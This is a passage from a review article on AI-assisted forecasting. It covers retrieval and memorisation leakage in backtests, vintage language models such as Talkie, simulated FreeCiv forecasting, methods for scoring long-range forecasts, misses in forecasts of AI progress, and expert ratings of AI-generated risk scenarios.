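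Each model forecasts twice, once from its own knowledge and once after searching the archive. The gap between the two scores measures how much the evidence helps. Anything the model remembers from training should affect both forecasts, so it changes the gap much less than it changes either score.

Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. The models were fairly weak forecasters, and without search, five of the nine did worse than they would have by always answering 0.5.

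Retrieval helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices, where people on Reddit discuss concrete facts before the event. It did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart that week. The answer was nearly always no, and models usually predicted that without the archive. When they searched it, they found fans predicting success for every plausible song and treated that enthusiasm as evidence. Across the eight models with detailed records, searching turned 31 more entertainment forecasts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the markets that stayed open longest, it spoiled 144 forecasts and corrected 106, perhaps because speculation had more time to accumulate.

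That is a warning for anyone who wants to use AI to scan for weak signals, since early talk about a new technology is also mostly enthusiasm. However, the test set favoured retrieval. An automated judge, which was given each market's outcome, rated the evidence in the archive for each side, and the researchers kept only markets where it found strong evidence. This excludes events that nobody on Reddit anticipated. The horizon was also short, with a median of 23 days between the forecast date and the market's close. When the researchers moved the forecast date to different points in each market's life, the scores of the two models they tried hardly changed.

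### Testing what a model remembers

Hindcast controls what a model can look up, but not what it has already learned in training. In *Reading or Remembering?*, published in November, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured that memory directly. They gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the American economy had grown faster than 2% a year in that quarter. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should score 0.5.

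The comparison models were ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before a certain date. The version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 over all the quarters and 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. It presumably relied on general associations with dates and eras. A score above 0.5 therefore does not prove that a model remembers the outcomes. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat ChronoGPT when each question went to a version whose training data ended before the outcome.

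The researchers then tested whether this memory improves forecasts. Each model read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve, and a statistical program used its readings to estimate economic growth in the current quarter. When the readings came from models that could have known the outcome, the error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with readings from ChronoGPT, which had no such memory. The test used 150 estimates covering 50 quarters, and it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement was at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model.

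The test therefore could not have found an advantage of the size it was meant to detect, so the null result does not show that the forecasts were free of leaked knowledge. The program also estimated growth no better than an average of past growth rates, which left little skill to improve. Stock returns provide more data. Arunkumar and colleagues note that tests on stock returns with DatedGPT, a similar family of models, found better predictions when the models' training text covered the outcome period.

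Long-range backtests would have even less statistical power. Fifty quarters span twelve and a half years, which is long enough for only one non-overlapping ten-year forecast.

### Talkie and other vintage models

A more thorough solution is a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was the largest vintage model when it was released in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

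To see how well Talkie anticipates later events, they took almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times's "On This Day" feature and measured how surprising the model found each one. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the surprise is:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

For example, if the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. The average surprise by decade rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

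Surprise depends on wording as well as on events, so a description full of unfamiliar names and words such as "software" will score high even if the event was predictable. Once most of the vocabulary is unfamiliar, surprise may have little room to grow, so the plateau doesn't show that Talkie predicts the 2000s about as well as the 1970s. The measure also doesn't compare what happened with what could have happened instead. A better test would pair each real event with several invented ones from the same year, written in the same style, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real one.

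Talkie's training data also included some information from after its cutoff. Its answer to a question about who was president in 1936 included Franklin Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and several New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another, but they also report that the larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through books catalogued with the wrong date, or through old books with modern introductions and footnotes. These leaks may have made events of the 1940s look less surprising than they should, which could partly explain why the rise is clearest in the 1950s. Present-day Claude models are another source of contamination for the chat version, because the researchers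 used them to grade its answers and converse with it during training.

A model may not use what it has read about a later event. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. It is hard to know how much of this failure of foresight comes from the date of its training text and how much from the model's limited ability.

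*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, gives some idea of those limits. Talkie scored highest when the test measured which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability. When models had to write their own answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, Talkie's chat version scored 6.3 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8. Scenarios written by Talkie would therefore probably understate what it has learned about its own time.

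Other vintage models allow forecasts from different starting dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, and a set of 2,344 historical events for testing the model's knowledge and whether any of it postdates the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of Polish vintage models, also lists versions of Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and versions of ChronoGPT with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The ChronoGPT version with a 2015 cutoff could make ten-year forecasts that researchers could score today. But the people writing the questions would still know what happened, so a vintage model removes only one source of leakage.

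The forecasting results so far concern much shorter horizons. *NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026) tests a model first trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and then adapted to transcripts of earnings calls up to 2023. The model predicted whether executives would say a given word on their company's next call, which people can bet on at the exchange Kalshi. On 70,231 contracts from 2025 and 2026, it did 2.7% better than a forecast based only on how often the word had come up before, about the same improvement as models trained on modern text. Combining its forecast with the market price a week before the call gave a Brier score 2.3% lower than that of the price alone.

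Vatsal also compared backtests on years covered by the models' training text with results on later years. The backtests overstated the skill of a model trained on modern financial text 5.5 times as much as they overstated NoLBERT's. Using old training text therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on this task and to make backtests much more reliable. But predicting an executive's word choice a week ahead has little to do with strategy, and no one seems to have published scored ten-year forecasts from a vintage model.

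### When more capable models forecast worse

Simulated worlds also avoid leakage, because their events are not in a model's training data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ran games of FreeCiv, an open-source game about building empires, between computer players. They paused each game partway through and had language models forecast each empire's later treasury, territory and population. The models gave a range of values, including a 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed only one time in ten.

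The researchers measured the correlation between models' forecasting accuracy and their general ability. More capable models tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon, where the correlation was +0.67, but worse at the longest, where it was −0.42.

The reason appears to be accelerating growth combined with a possible regime change, a break after which the old pattern no longer holds. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure ended the growth, and +0.61 when the growth was linear and ended the same way. More capable models were better at recognising exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their range but left the bottom about where it was.

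The penalty for this upper-tail error depends on how the researchers score the 90th percentile. If the outcome is lower than the forecast, the penalty is 0.1 times the distance between them, and if it is higher, 0.9 times. Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 cases a day. One model puts its 90th percentile at 5,000, and another extends the trend and puts it at 100,000.

| Eventual cases per day | Penalty for 5,000 | Penalty for 100,000 |
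|---|---|---|
| 200 | 480 | 9,980 |
| 100,000 | 85,500 | 0 |

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the higher figure is the better forecast only when the chance of 100,000 cases is more than 10%. If the true chance is 3%, the second model will do worse on average, though it will look much better in the rare year when cases do reach 100,000.

A yes-or-no question can miss this error. If both models give a 40% chance that cases will be above 1,000, their Brier scores on that question are identical. In the FreeCiv games, more capable models gave worse ranges but did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds (+0.45). The live tournaments and most of the training experiments use yes-or-no questions, so they could reward a model for improving on those questions while its estimates of the extremes got worse.

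The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices after 2005 and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because they knew the trend had broken, so the cases can't show how often the problem arises. Their stronger test used 1,339 measles seasons, severe or not, in American states and territories from 1928 to 1962. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 at twenty weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

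The main tests gave the models numbers without labels. Adding labels helped only sometimes. Telling the models the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series turned the correlation positive, but their training data covers the pandemic, so this may reflect memory rather than judgment. Labels made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models could almost always identify the crisis when asked. Forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

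The claim in the paper's subtitle that capable models do worse "when it matters most" is too strong. In the measles data, their higher upper estimates were closer to the truth in severe seasons but further from it in the far more common mild ones, and a hospital might prefer overestimating to underestimating. The newest model tested was Opus 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a companion benchmark, suggests that simulated worlds can also expose errors on yes-or-no questions. It compares each forecast with the event's probability in the simulated world rather than with a single outcome. On 750 FreeCiv questions where that probability was neither very high nor very low, 24 models had an average squared error of 0.141, whereas always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.075.

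The upper-tail error matters for strategic foresight because many long-range decisions depend on the range of outcomes rather than on a single threshold. A port authority choosing the size of a terminal needs to know how much traffic there could plausibly be in 2045, and the probability that traffic will exceed today's level is not much help. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole range of a forecast, or at least several high thresholds. Planners could also ask for a separate forecast of what happens if growth stops, so that this possibility can't appear in the model's reasoning but be missing from its numbers.

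## Judging long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known

Leakage makes backtests hard to trust over long horizons, so researchers also look for ways to judge forecasts about the future before the outcomes are known. Even researchers willing to wait need these methods, because there are rarely enough long-range questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

### How many questions a comparison needs

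Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.01 on average. The difference varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the power of the test), and accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The matching values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96, so the number of questions they need is:

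*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² ≈ 1,760

Reliably detecting a gap of 0.02, the gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025, would take about 440 questions. With 40 questions, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.15 / √40 ≈ 0.066, not much less than the superforecasters' score of 0.081.

Few sets of ten-year questions contain close to 1,760, and old predictions don't make up the shortfall. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded forecasting research, notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the statistics needed to check it may no longer be reliable.

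The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. Ten-year questions about oil demand, shipping and car sales all depend on the same world economy, so a forecaster who is right about growth tends to do well on all of them. If the score differences have an average correlation of 0.05, then 1,760 questions carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would never raise that figure above 20.

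### Does early accuracy predict later accuracy?

If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over 25, planners could choose forecasters by their short-term record. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the longest test of this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They asked 13 professionals in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, they could score all the answers to 42 questions about countries openly becoming nuclear powers and 40 about changes to national borders.

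On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the other participants 0.057. The specialists' score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, still better than the 0.12 that a forecaster would have scored at 25 years by always predicting no change. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Accuracy therefore lasted longer where specialists had started with an advantage.

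This is encouraging, but it compares groups and topics, so it doesn't show that the best individuals at five years were still the best at 25. The horizons also overlap. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 counted as a "yes" for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who predicted them got credit three times. Only three countries changed their nuclear status in the whole period, and two did so in the same year.

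Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Given one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that did not, specialists rated the first as more likely to acquire them 97% of the time, and generalists did so 89% of the time. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the good results came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted participants.

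A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. They recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. When a disaster happens, lowering the forecast from 5% to 1% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty from 3.0 to 4.6.

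In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

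So far 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on these, and individuals did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

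That result means the short-term record gives no reason to prefer either the pessimists or the optimists. With 38 questions and such similar scores, though, a real relationship between short-term accuracy and pessimism would have been hard to find. The result also doesn't show that early accuracy fails to predict later accuracy, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years.

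### Consistency checks

Consistency checks, like those that Chandak and colleagues ran on their trained model, can expose some errors immediately. Suppose a model gives a canal a 60% chance of opening by 2040 and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not opening by then. A gambler who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the canal opens by 2040 and 55 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the gambler is certain to lose 15 cents.

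Checks on long-range forecasts often use time. The chance that something happens within 25 years can't be lower than the chance that it happens within ten. If the yearly risk *f* is constant and each year is independent, the risk over *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. By the same rule, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25.

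Tetlock and colleagues used the rule to calculate later forecasts from their participants' five-year forecasts. The participants' actual later forecasts differed from the calculated ones by 0.08 on average. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their later forecasts too little. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the rule. This suggests that consistency and accuracy go together, but 65% of all the forecasts were zero, and someone who always forecasts zero fits the rule without needing to understand how risk accumulates.

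A forecast can reasonably depart from the rule, because risks change. A country with an advanced weapons programme may be most likely to test a bomb in the next few years. A more serious weakness is that the rule doesn't show which yearly risk is right. With a yearly risk of 1%, the formula gives 5% over five years and 22% over 25. With a yearly risk of 10%, it gives 41% and 93%. Both sets are consistent but would lead to very different plans. A model trained to pass such checks could learn the formula without learning anything about the risk.

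Consistency checks are still an easy way to reject bad forecasts, particularly from AI systems, which can answer thousands of related questions. But the checks can't be used to choose between the forecasts that pass.

### Early indicators

Another approach is to find a near-term event whose outcome would be evidence about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave it a 20% chance and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

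Suppose both groups agree that an indicator has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The concerned group should raise its estimate from 20% to 43% if the indicator appears and lower it to 11% if it doesn't. The sceptics would go from 0.12% to only 0.36% if it appeared, because they started so low. They would need to see about five independent indicators of this strength to reach the concerned group's starting estimate of 20%.

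Researchers can score forecasts of the indicator in 2030, but judgments about how the indicator relates to the later outcome remain unscored. A forecaster could predict every indicator correctly and still misjudge that relationship. The two groups may well disagree about the 60% and the 20%.

AI progress provides an example of a doubtful link between an early indicator and the outcome it is meant to predict. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of this benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Someone who used the benchmark to predict how much work AI can take over would have expected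 far too much, even if they had forecast the benchmark perfectly.

Indicators may be more useful for helping planners decide when to reconsider than for ranking forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends agreeing on observable triggers in advance. One of its triggers is AI automating more than half of AI research, after which planners would have to revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios. Shell's managers could have used the levelling-off of American gas production as one such trigger in 1972.

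### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring uses other forecasters' judgment in place of the unknown outcome. Researchers put skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. They can score the predictions as soon as both groups have answered. If the other group's median is 12%, a prediction of 10% gets a squared error of 0.0004 and a prediction of 30% gets 0.0324.

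Forecasters can be rewarded for predicting what another careful group will conclude, on the assumption that the best way to do this is to study the question carefully themselves. This makes it possible to reward effort on questions about 2100, or even on questions that will never resolve, but the scores are only as good as the other group's judgment.

The main weakness of scoring forecasters against another group's answers is that it discourages unusual views. A forecaster who has noticed a weak signal might think the true probability is 40% but expect the other group to miss the signal and answer 12%. If the group does answer 12%, predicting 12% brings no penalty, while answering 40% brings a penalty of 0.078. The score therefore penalizes reporting the weak signals that scanning is meant to find. In 1972, a Shell planner judged against other oil companies' planners would have scored best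 by predicting that oil would stay plentiful.

Agreement between forecasters could be even weaker evidence of accuracy when the forecasters are AI models rather than people. Two copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly whatever the truth was, and different models share many of their errors. Agreement within a mixed group of people and models would be a stronger test.

Predictions about opinions can also be confused with predictions about events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of 339 experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Readers found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers, and the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

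### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Conditional forecasts can split a long-range forecast into parts, some of which resolve early, and they show which assumptions the forecast depends on. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years at 18%. One thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb.

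The two would receive the same score for their overall forecast, although they disagree about both survival and the weapon. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so one forecaster was nearly right about survival and the other about the weapon. If they had compared their assumptions and each adopted the other's better estimate, both would have forecast 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

For planners, comparing choices is the more important use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help decision-makers judge whether their actions would change that chance. They want forecasters to compare the outlook under different investments or diplomatic strategies.

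Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance, getting 1,760 scored answers would take about 17,600 questions. The least likely conditions are therefore the hardest to test, although they are often the most interesting ones for strategy.

AI systems were also worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Alexander reports that the models seemed partly to misunderstand the concept of a conditional question. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and they expect gradual improvement. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

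### The difference between conditional and causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose a port authority is considering a new terminal, and world trade over the next twenty years is equally likely to be strong or weak. The authority has an 80% chance of building if trade is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Traffic has a 60% chance of doubling if trade is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak, whether or not the terminal is built.

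| | Terminal built | Not built |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that traffic doubles, strong trade | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that traffic doubles, weak trade | 10% | 10% |
| Conditional forecast, trade unknown | 50% | 20% |
| Causal forecast, trade unknown | 35% | 35% |

The conditional forecasts are correct. Someone who learns in 2040 that the authority built the terminal can infer that trade was probably strong, and so traffic probably doubled. But an authority that took the 50% and the 20% to be the result of its own decision would build a terminal with no benefit. A causal forecast estimates what would happen if the authority built the terminal regardless of trade, so it gives strong and weak trade equal weight in both columns.

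The example suggests a remedy, which experts also described to Alexander. Forecasters can ask for separate conditional forecasts for strong and weak trade, and do the same for every other factor that might affect both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

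This only works if somebody thinks of the right factors, so an overlooked common cause is another kind of hidden assumption. Adding every factor one can think of can also cause errors. If the terminal would attract new shipping lines, for example, holding their number fixed would hide part of the terminal's effect.

### Replaying FreeCiv

We can't learn the right answer to a causal question from history, because nobody can go back and build the terminal in a year when the authority decided against it. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore plans to use the strategy game FreeCiv. Alexander describes the plan, which relies on loading a saved game, changing exactly one thing and playing on. FreeCiv is also the game in which Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts.

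Suppose the researchers save a game at turn 100, run it a thousand times from that point, and ask how wealthy an empire will be at turn 200 if it attacks its neighbour at turn 150. To score the conditional forecast, they would look only at the runs in which the empire attacked without being made to, and in most of those it might already have been rich. To score the causal forecast, they would make it attack at turn 150 in one set of runs, prevent it from attacking in another, and compare the results. A system that gave the same answer to both questions would be confusing them.

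The game also avoids the sample-size problem, because researchers can run it many times and compare a forecast with how often the outcome occurs. No other method in this section allows that comparison for distant outcomes.

Skill at forecasting in a game like FreeCiv may not transfer to the real world. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in both. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it. FreeCiv has fixed rules that models can learn, whereas a real port authority may face a cause that nobody has considered.

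### Forecasts of AI progress

None of these substitutes shows whether a forecaster can still forecast well when the old pattern stops applying. Forecasts of AI progress can test this, because they resolve within a few years and the pace of progress has changed in that time.

The best-known miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib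 communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

The 5% looks like a reasonable use of base rates, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, which is about 4% a year. But that rate comes from a time when only people were working on them.

Other forecasts, on slightly different questions, were also too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. It could stay open long after mathematicians have accepted the result, and the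 prizes also remain unclaimed.

A well-calibrated forecaster's 5% events happen one time in twenty, so one such event happening does not refute the forecast. People also remember the unlikely events that happened and forget the many that didn't. Alexander notes that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI.

But a miss is still some evidence. Suppose a rival forecaster had given the proof a 40% chance, eight times the probability in the original forecast. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the rival by eight to one. This holds only if the rival made the forecast in advance, since anyone can produce a better number afterwards.

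Several misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss than one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to its gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. By these forecasts, the chance of all four happening can't be more than 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. It would be about 0.003% if the outcomes were independent, but they weren't, since faster AI progress would make all of them more likely. Subject experts did better, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

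Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compiled a wider record covering 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
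| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

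Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised this to about 75%. The record supports the criticism that most forecasters were slow to accept that technical progress had sped up, but they were right that the wider economy would change slowly.

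Todd's explanation fits this. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the two. A halfway number can be the best single forecast even if nobody expects that outcome. If a test score will reach 20% on the old trend and 90% on the new one, and both are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 55%. A planner would learn more from seeing both 20% and 90%, along with the sign that would show which trend was continuing.

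## Studies of scenarios written by AI systems

Planners need scenarios rather than a forecast when they want to see both how change could happen slowly and how it could happen fast, and which events would lead to each. AI systems can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes, so judging the scenarios is harder than producing them. Researchers have mostly asked people to rate them, and have rarely compared a whole set with what happened later.

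### Early tests with GPT-3 and GPT-4

The first studies tested whether readers could tell AI-written scenarios from human-written ones. For *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) collected 1,080 short scenarios about Europe from 238 reports by public institutions and had each model write another 1,080 one-sentence scenarios. In a blind test, 42 experts in foresight and AI could not reliably tell the human scenarios from the AI ones, and they rated the human scenarios as the least human-like.

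That is a weak test, because a single sentence has no room for the chain of events that makes a scenario useful. The models also wrote much the same thing whatever the date. Asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-4 wrote each time that renewable hydrogen would become an important source of energy, and GPT-3.5 repeated one sentence word for word. Current models are far more capable, so this failure is mostly of historical interest, but the study is still a good reason not to treat "experts couldn't tell the difference" as evidence of quality.

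### The Futures Wheel study

A Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that starts with one change, asks what would follow from it, and then asks what would follow from each answer. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had a language model do this for four AI products at different stages of development:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people, already in wide use
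- a soft toy that answers children's science questions, available as an early version
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, in small trials
- an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers, so far only a concept

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-5 because it was about 75 times cheaper to run. They had it play six participants who differed only in their attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences were bad.

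Each simulated participant worked alone through three rounds. It listed the product's immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and finally systemic consequences, meaning large effects on markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The model then sorted its answers into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

The researchers ran this 30 times for each product. An average run produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot), which came down to between 27 and 47 unique risks. When the researchers pooled the runs, the number of unique risks levelled off after about 20 runs. The model had run out of new answers to that prompt, but had not necessarily covered everything that could happen.

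Some of the "unique" items also overlap. The program removed only items with exactly the same meaning, which in one run was two out of 27. The published griefbot list includes mental health systems facing "overwhelming demand", facing "increased demand" and being "overburdened" as three separate risks, though a planner would probably count them as one.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in their own Futures Wheels. Some worked without help and others could ask an AI for suggestions, which left only six people in each group for each product. Experts without AI help came up with 7 to 17 risks per product by the researchers' main count, while the AI lists that went forward for rating had 25 to 32. With AI help, both groups came closer to the AI's total and sometimes matched it.

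### How the experts rated the risks

In all, 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. The researchers published detailed comparisons for three of the products. The table compares the AI's risks with those of people who had no AI help. The ratings run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| Rating | Toy: AI | Toy: people | Griefbot: AI | Griefbot: people | Dying app: AI | Dying app: people |
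|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% | 68% | 78% | 52% | 78% | 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Specific to this product | 3.02 | 3.54 | 2.82 | 2.91 | 2.87 | 3.54 |
| Novelty | 2.88 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Background knowledge needed | 3.60 | 2.54 | 3.63 | 2.75 | 3.65 | 2.95 |
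| Useful for policy | 3.73 | 3.85 | 4.03 | 3.16 | 3.96 | 3.80 |

The AI's risks were rated more systemic and somewhat more severe, but also harder to understand and less specific to the product. Novelty ratings were close to the middle of the scale for both the AI's and people's risks, and neither was consistently higher. Fröhling and colleagues write in their abstract that experts' risks were "judged more likely", but these ratings do not support that. People's risks were rated more likely only for the dying app, by 0.02, and much less likely for the griefbot.

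The difference in systemic risks looks larger in the headline counts than in the table. By those counts, 103 of the AI's 110 risks were systemic, compared with only 12% of the experts' griefbot risks. The counts probably include a risk as systemic only if most of its raters called it that, so a risk that 45% of raters called systemic would be left out. The shares in the table avoid that problem.

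The comparison has a flaw, because 170 experts rated the AI's risks and a different 120 rated the people's. An expert who has just read about a dozen collapsing institutions may rate the next risk differently from one who has been reading about children falling behind at school. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, which helps, but it would have been better for every expert to rate a mixture of the AI's risks and the people's.

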